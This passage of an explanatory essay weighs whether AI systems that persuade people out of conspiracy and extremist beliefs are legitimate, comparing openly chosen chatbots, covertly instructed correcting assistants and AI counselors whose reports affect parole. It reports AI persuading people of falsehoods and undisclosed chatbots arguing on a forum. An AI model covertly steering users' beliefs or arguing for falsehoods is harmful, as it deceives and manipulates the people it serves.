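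But having friends who share a belief is different from belonging to a group that punishes people for giving it up and drills them in answering objections. In the 2026 experiments, people who had heard more counterarguments were about as easy to persuade as others, but those who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their beliefs less. Members of a movement that teaches them to dismiss objections may resemble the people who had found earlier counterarguments weak.

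The experiments also targeted different beliefs from the ones that most concern counterterrorism officials. Someone who accepts an AI's evidence that no elite is plotting to replace white people may still think that violence against immigrants is justified, for reasons that no statistic addresses. None of the conspiracy experiments measured whether people became less willing to use violence or left an extremist group. In one, the dialogue made participants more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but it did not significantly reduce their already low intention to join protests in support of it.

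Exit programs could test chatbots on people more like the ones they want to reach. For example, a program could randomly show people who search for extremist material an advertisement for either an openly labeled debunking chatbot or its usual hotline. It could then compare how many people in each group started a conversation, asked for help and were still in contact with a counselor six months later.

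## Whether gentle and accurate correction by AI would be legitimate

An AI system that changed beliefs reliably and never lied, threatened anyone or lost patience would avoid most of what made thought reform and the Xinjiang centers so cruel. But the same system could either answer people who came looking for an argument or report on people who had no choice about talking to it.

### Three ways to use the same system

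The same accurate and courteous model could be deployed in three ways. People visit the *chosen chatbot* because they want to test a belief. The *correcting assistant* helps with letters, homework and recipes. Its users don't know that its operator has told it to correct certain beliefs whenever they come up. The *AI counselor* talks to prisoners or benefit claimants and writes a report that officials read before deciding on parole or payments.

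| | Chosen chatbot | Correcting assistant | AI counselor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts** | The user | The operator, while the user is doing something else | An official |
| **Freedom to stop** | Complete | Real, but the user may need the assistant for work | Small, because the report will mention it |
| **Disclosure** | The site states its aim | None | The person knows the aim but not how officials weigh his answers |
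| **Penalties** | None | None | Later parole or lost payments |
| **Access to rival views** | Open | Open, but the user may not realize he should look | Limited in prison, open to a claimant |
| **Choice of target** | The user names the belief | The company | The state |
| **Scale** | Everyone who visits | Possibly hundreds of millions of people | Everyone whose case the agency handles |

A chatbot that people choose to use most resembles an exit program, since the user makes contact and can leave. DebunkBot nearly fits this description, although someone else can start the conversation. David Rand, one of its creators, told To Vima that someone who wants to talk a friend out of a conspiracy theory should open the site on a phone and get the friend to talk to it. The friend can hand the phone back, but he didn't go looking for the site.

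A user who wants to test a belief may also want a tool that can leave it unchanged. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, researchers instructed the AI to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents a prototype called CONSIDER, which lets users engage with a coherent moral view opposed to their own. Its designers do not count a shift to a more moderate opinion as a success.

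The comparison to an exit program fails because the chatbot, unlike Eva's coach, has never left a movement. A coach can also learn from a client and change his mind. Gulf Times' *The Threat of Persuasive AI* points out that a chatbot can hardly be persuaded in this sense. A user may get it to concede a point, but it will probably take its original position again with the next user. One participant in the 2024 experiments gave up, saying "I can't argue with a computer."

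The correcting assistant most resembles Moonshot's Redirect Method, whose ads also hid the aim of changing people's minds. But a searcher could ignore the ads and read the ordinary results, while the assistant puts its correction inside the answer the user asked for. It also costs far less per person than a human program. Effort and opportunity limit human persuasion, as *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) observes, but AI can work continuously on vast audiences. The limits on human persuasion gave people some protection, because no agency would pay a mentor to visit everyone with an odd but harmless opinion.

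The AI counselor resembles the programs in Saudi Arabia and Singapore, where a detainee's release depends partly on how counselors or officials assess him. If prisoners can earn parole by agreeing with it, it also shares the defect of the inducements in Kang's case. A chatbot can store every word a prisoner types, whereas a cleric remembers only some of a conversation and writes down less. Officials can search the chatbot's records years later for signs that nobody was looking for at the time. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn that such transcripts may identify people even after researchers remove their names, because the stories in them are so specific.

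In all three deployments, one system also replaces many mentors. Suppose 10,000 human mentors are each wrong on 2 percent of the subjects they discuss, and their mistakes are unrelated. On any one subject, about 200 of them are wrong, so clients who compare notes have a good chance of finding the mistake. If a single system with the same error rate talks to all the clients, it misleads every one of them on the same 2 percent of subjects, and comparing notes doesn't help.

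### The argument for correcting everyone

Someone who wants to use AI to correct beliefs throughout a society could defend it like this:

1. It is legitimate to offer true reasons to a willing adult.
2. An AI system can do that and nothing else.
3. Doing it for everyone adds no wrong.
4. Therefore, it is legitimate to correct everyone's beliefs this way.

This argument is strong because each of its three premises seems modest and the conclusion follows if all three are true. A critic therefore has to say which premise is false.

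### When true reasons can wrong someone

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful rational persuasion online* that rational persuasion can wrong people, though philosophers have often treated it as the harmless alternative to manipulation. On their account, you rationally persuade someone if you intentionally get him to adopt an attitude only by giving him reasons, and he adopts it because he recognizes some of them. They imagine a woman who has just learned that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. An acquaintance presses excellent arguments on her before she has had time to think. Even if the arguments are all sound, it is not the acquaintance's place to press them.

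Power over the listener can make good arguments objectionable too. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) describes a doctor who keeps urging a patient to use a particular device. The patient would be rational to agree, but the doctor also decides which treatments he can have, which adds pressure beyond the arguments themselves. The AI counselor is in the doctor's position. A prisoner it convinces can't easily tell how much of his agreement comes from wanting to go home.

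The objection to gentle and accurate correction by AI does not depend on its arguments being too strong. Many philosophers assume that influence is permissible only if it is easy to resist. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and ‘Easy Resistibility’* argues that this view has trouble accounting for ordinary rational persuasion if "easy" means that resisting takes little effort. A good proof is very hard to resist, but nobody thinks that a mathematician wrongs her students by showing them one.

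A person must also be willing to have the particular conversation. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. Wardle and colleagues consider it unethical that researchers used chatbots there without permission and against the forum's rules. The forum's users were willing to hear opposing arguments, but they had not agreed to hear them from undisclosed chatbots in an experiment.

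An assistant that corrects people raises this problem constantly, because someone who asks for help with a cover letter has agreed only to that. Yet it would be strange to forbid an assistant to point out mistakes. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, treats unrequested correction as a way of supporting the user's agency, on the grounds that misinformed people may act against their own goals. It gives an assistant a dense paragraph that contains one false claim and no request, and checks whether the assistant corrects the claim. If a user asks for a meal plan and mentions that his medicine works best with grapefruit juice, when the combination is dangerous, he would surely want to know.

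Other corrections do not help users do what they set out to do. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) warns that assistants for note-taking, brainstorming or emotional support may correct statements that users only wanted them to record or quote. A woman writing down what her late father believed about the moon landings does not need the assistant to correct his beliefs.

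The premise about true reasons is correct if the person is willing to discuss this subject with this kind of partner, and if the partner has no power over him. The chosen chatbot meets both conditions, but the AI counselor fails the second. The correcting assistant meets the first only when an error affects something the user is trying to do, or when the user has agreed to be corrected on other matters.

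### Whether AI can give only true reasons

The experiments on conspiracy theories provide some support for the second premise. Most of the effect came from evidence and argument, and Costello and colleagues found that the AI had a larger effect on people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a measure of willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. In the first of the 2024 experiments, belief fell by about 3.7 points more among people who scored one standard deviation higher. We would expect this if the AI worked by giving people reasons. Participants filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have led some of them to see themselves as more open-minded. But average scores were about the same whether or not people had argued with the AI.

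An AI system can persuade with reasons, but unless someone instructs it to be accurate, it may promote falsehoods about as effectively as truths. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an earlier account of the experiments that showed this, adds that people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard the case against. A user's trust in an AI is therefore poor evidence that it has been accurate.

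This is also a problem for people who have talked to the honest version. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers a future in which AI is far more persuasive than humans but not reliably truthful, and argues that people would then have less justification for any belief they formed through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. If you learn that a red light is shining on a wall, the wall's red appearance is no longer good evidence that it is red, even if it is. Similarly, if you know that machines can make either side of a question sound convincing, one side's sounding convincing is only weak evidence that it is right.

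McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, is less worried about the rationality of individuals, because people also lie and make mistakes, and someone who changes their mind after weighing a chatbot's good arguments is responding normally to evidence. That seems right for arguments the person can check, such as a calculation or a quotation from a public document. It is less reassuring when the chatbot's case rests on dozens of claims that the person has no time to look up.

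*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that persuasion with a good aim may still use manipulative means, and that a chatbot's influence may not reflect any identifiable human intention. According to Wardle and colleagues, the AI in the 2024 experiments wrote about 1.4 million words from instructions one paragraph long. It often used techniques from motivational interviewing, the method Eva's coach used, though nobody had told it to. These techniques are respectable, but a model could adopt worse ones in the same way. An operator who promises that a system gives only true reasons therefore has to keep checking what it writes.

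Even with perfect checking, true reasons can support a false conclusion. In 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. An accurate AI system would have told anyone who suspected bacteria that the stomach was thought too acidic for bacteria to live in, and it could have cited real studies and experts. Without telling any lies, it would have talked people out of a belief that turned out to be true. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, later showed that a bacterium causes many ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005.

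John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility. An operator who corrects an opinion doesn't silence it, so he can assume less, but he still assumes that the question is settled enough for his system to push everyone in the same direction. If he chooses 1,000 beliefs to correct and 98 percent of them are false, the system will argue against 20 true ones. A well-informed system may fail to talk people out of true beliefs, since in the 2024 experiments belief in conspiracies that really happened did not fall significantly. That protection is weakest when the best available evidence is misleading, as it once was about the cause of ulcers.

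Wardle and colleagues want an independent board to assess the ethics of trying to persuade people on particular topics. A board could rule out the worst topics, especially if it published its list and heard objections. But people who object to persuasion on a topic will often reject the board's judgment too. McKenna gives the example of health officials who use AI to promote a new vaccine. Any rule for using the system properly will require truth or good evidence, and people who doubt that the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks will deny that the officials have met that requirement.

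### What changes when everyone hears the same case

Many actions are harmful only when everyone does them. A member of a crowd guessing the weight of an ox will probably guess better after asking an expert. But if everyone copies the same expert, the crowd's average guess can be no better than the expert's, and the crowd loses whatever its members knew separately. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) proposes a test for AI systems that applies to such cases. The test is whether a policy for forming beliefs would undermine collective inquiry if people generally adopted it.

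Mill gave three reasons why a society should want some people to disagree with the majority. The dissenters may be right. They may be mostly wrong but hold a part of the truth that the majority has missed. And if they are entirely wrong, arguing with them keeps the majority from holding its view as a "dead dogma" that nobody could defend. All three benefits go mainly to people other than the dissenter, so a conversation that corrects him can leave him better informed but everyone else slightly worse off. The premise that scale adds no wrong does not account for this loss.

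Opponents of AI correction can't easily rely on Mill, however. He objected to punishing or silencing dissenters, but he approved of reasoning with mistaken people, persuading them and even pleading with them. He presumably pictured many people doing this, with different opinions and limited time. His approval doesn't obviously extend to one company's model producing arguments for the same conclusion in every conversation.

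McKenna accepts Mill's point for whole societies but considers it too demanding for individuals. Most people can leave the arguments about monetary policy to others, but something has gone badly wrong if nobody can explain both sides. He is unsure whether AI will lead to this, because he sees no clear reason why people would stop constructing arguments themselves. He is more concerned about power in what he calls the marketplace of arguments. Producing and spreading arguments used to take time and labor, so no one could supply most of them. A few companies can now produce them in enormous quantities, which would give those companies too much influence over public debate even if they meant well.

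*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly objects that overemphasizing accuracy could produce "epistemic monocultures" in which dissent and minority views fade. It cites a comparison of 21 language models from seven providers that found measurable political leanings, though this doesn't show that users are drifting toward them. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot barely moved opinion, which suggests that any drift from ordinary use may be slow, but an operator who set out to correct everyone would be trying to speed up that drift.

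Some of the uniformity in a model's replies may arise before anyone uses it. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that developers who discard disagreements among the people designing and evaluating a system may end up with one that reflects dominant views. For example, if seven of ten reviewers judge a reply about immigration fair and the developer records only the majority verdict, the model's training won't include the other three reviewers' reasons for objecting.

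### People who hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran identified another way in which scale matters. In a 1987 article and his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he described preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. The pressure may come from the state or from neighbors, or be partly imagined. To keep up the pretense, people also hide the facts and arguments behind their real views, so others don't learn the dissenters' reasons or how many dissenters there really are.

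A correcting assistant could have this effect without penalizing anyone. Users would learn from its replies which opinions it corrects, and if they knew it kept a record, many would stop mentioning those opinions. The operator would see fewer mistaken statements each month and might conclude that the corrections were working.

Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions take people by surprise, and the same idea shows how little persuasion it can take to silence dissent. Suppose ten people in a town oppose a policy. The boldest will speak regardless of what others do. The next will speak if at least one other person does, the third if at least two do, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine others. At first, all ten speak. Then an AI system honestly persuades the boldest. The tenth now hears only eight other critics and falls silent, which leaves too few for the ninth, and the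 silence spreads until nobody speaks.

The AI has changed one person's mind, but visible opposition would fall from ten people to none. The other nine still disagree, and each may believe that he is alone. A human friend could have had the same effect by persuading the same person. But a system that talks to everyone will reach the boldest dissenters everywhere, who are the easiest to find because they say what they think.

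### Replies to the objections about scale

A defender of universal correction can reply that false beliefs also do harm, often to people who don't hold them. A child whose parents think vaccines contain microchips may catch measles, and Jewish families suffer because of other people's conspiracy theories. The benefit of leaving a few more people with false beliefs for the sake of debate looks small compared with these harms. It would also be callous to leave someone mistaken because the mistake is useful to others.

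This reply succeeds against anyone who would withhold correction from a person who wants it. Mill's argument never required withholding it, since it gives no one a duty to stay wrong. But some false beliefs do far more harm than others, so the reply supports making an effort to correct dangerous ones, not correcting everyone about everything. It also doesn't justify keeping the correction secret, especially since being open about the AI's aim seems to make the correction only slightly less effective.

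Another reply is that people already face one-sided persuasion, so they would not be free of influence even if AI left their beliefs alone. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, uses the example of Claire, a white woman who grew up among racists and came to share their beliefs, and who later learns that science does not support them. Nobody forbids her to change her mind, but propagandists can use AI to target her, her social media may show her only people who agree with her, and statistics that link skin color to success may look like proof if nobody explains what causes the link. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which is openly speculative, suggests that AI might help people defend false beliefs indefinitely.

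That is a good reason to make a patient, well-informed opponent of racism available to Claire whenever she wants one, but a weaker reason to have that opponent seek out everybody. One-sided persuasion does less damage when people can hear several sides, so the remedy is to add voices, preferably from operators with different views. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) recommends building AI for "decentralized truth-seeking", in which systems support people's own inquiry and leave the conclusions to them. Such an AI might ask Claire what would explain the statistics if her belief were false, and let her look for the answer.

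The best reply is to limit correction to checkable facts. An assistant could say that a quotation is fake or that a vaccine contains no microchip, but stay out of arguments about whether the state should require vaccination. This would exclude most of the beliefs that political opponents fight over. Users could also find the assistant's mistakes more easily by following a link to the evidence.

But a company can be partisan while stating only facts. If its assistant corrects every exaggeration by the government's critics and ignores those by the government's supporters, the pattern favors one side even though each correction is true. To pass a role-reversal test, the company would have to apply one public rule to everyone's errors and let outsiders check that it had. Some claims that look factual also contain a judgment. Researchers can check whether a vaccine causes a certain side effect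 in one person in 50,000, but calling the vaccine "safe" depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

With these limits, a defender can justify a useful assistant that openly corrects factual errors relevant to what a user is doing, under a rule that favors no side, and lets the user turn the corrections off. This is much less than universal correction, since it gives up secrecy, most of the targets, and the aim of reaching people who would rather be left alone.

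### If every dissenter were honestly persuaded

Suppose all the practical objections disappear. In some country, 80 percent of people hold one view on a disputed question of fact and 20 percent reject it. Every dissenter agrees to talk to an AI system that states its aim, says only true things, and has no power over anyone, and all of them sincerely change their minds. Is the resulting agreement evidence that the majority was right?

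Complete agreement is evidence that the majority was right only if the system would have been less likely to produce it had the majority been wrong. Suppose an outside observer initially gives the majority an 80 percent chance of being right, and a system arguing for a correct majority would have a 90 percent chance of persuading everyone. The table shows how confident the observer should be that the majority was right after seeing everyone agree.

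| Chance of persuading everyone if the majority is wrong | Chance that the majority is right, given complete agreement |
|---|---|
| **90%** | 80% |
| **60%** | 86% |
| **30%** | 92% |
| **1%** | 99.7% |

The second row, for example, comes from 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6). Complete agreement is strong evidence only if honest arguments would almost never have persuaded people of a false view. In the experiments, an AI told to use only accurate arguments still raised belief in conspiracy theories a little. The new agreement would therefore be some evidence that the majority is right, but far from proof.

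A million converts are weaker evidence that the AI is right than they seem, because they all heard one system present one body of evidence. If a million people had investigated the question separately and reached the same answer, their agreement would be much stronger evidence. The converts' agreement is still some evidence, because dissenters have more reason than anyone to look for holes in the majority's case, and these dissenters found none they thought serious. It counts for more if many of them knew the subject well and took weeks to decide than if they gave in after eight minutes.

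In the original story, only the dissenters had to defend their view. An observer would learn more if an equally capable and honest system also made the dissenters' case to the majority. If the majority then kept their view while the dissenters gave theirs up, the majority probably had the better arguments. If each group converted to the other's view, the observer would learn little except that the systems were persuasive.

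A question of values, such as whether a country should pay everyone a basic income, may have no factual answer for the agreement to support. The agreement could still be worth having, since people find it easier to live under a policy they accept. But it would show that the policy is now popular, not that the majority had been right.

No individual in this story has a strong complaint. Each dissenter agreed to the conversation, heard the truth and made up his own mind. The society loses, because no one is left with a motive to find the majority's mistake if there is one. If every doctor who suspected that bacteria caused ulcers had been honestly persuaded otherwise in 1980, the agreement would have been sincere, reasonable and wrong, and it might have lasted much longer than it did.

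Mill thought that if an important truth had no opponents left, people should invent some and give them the best arguments a skillful devil's advocate could find. An AI system could do that very well. But Mill also thought that people need to hear arguments from someone who actually believes them, and Marshall's work on ulcers suggests why. When other doctors remained doubtful, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and made himself ill to show what they could do. A society could assign an AI system to look for evidence against its settled opinions, but somebody would first have to suspect that one of them was wrong.
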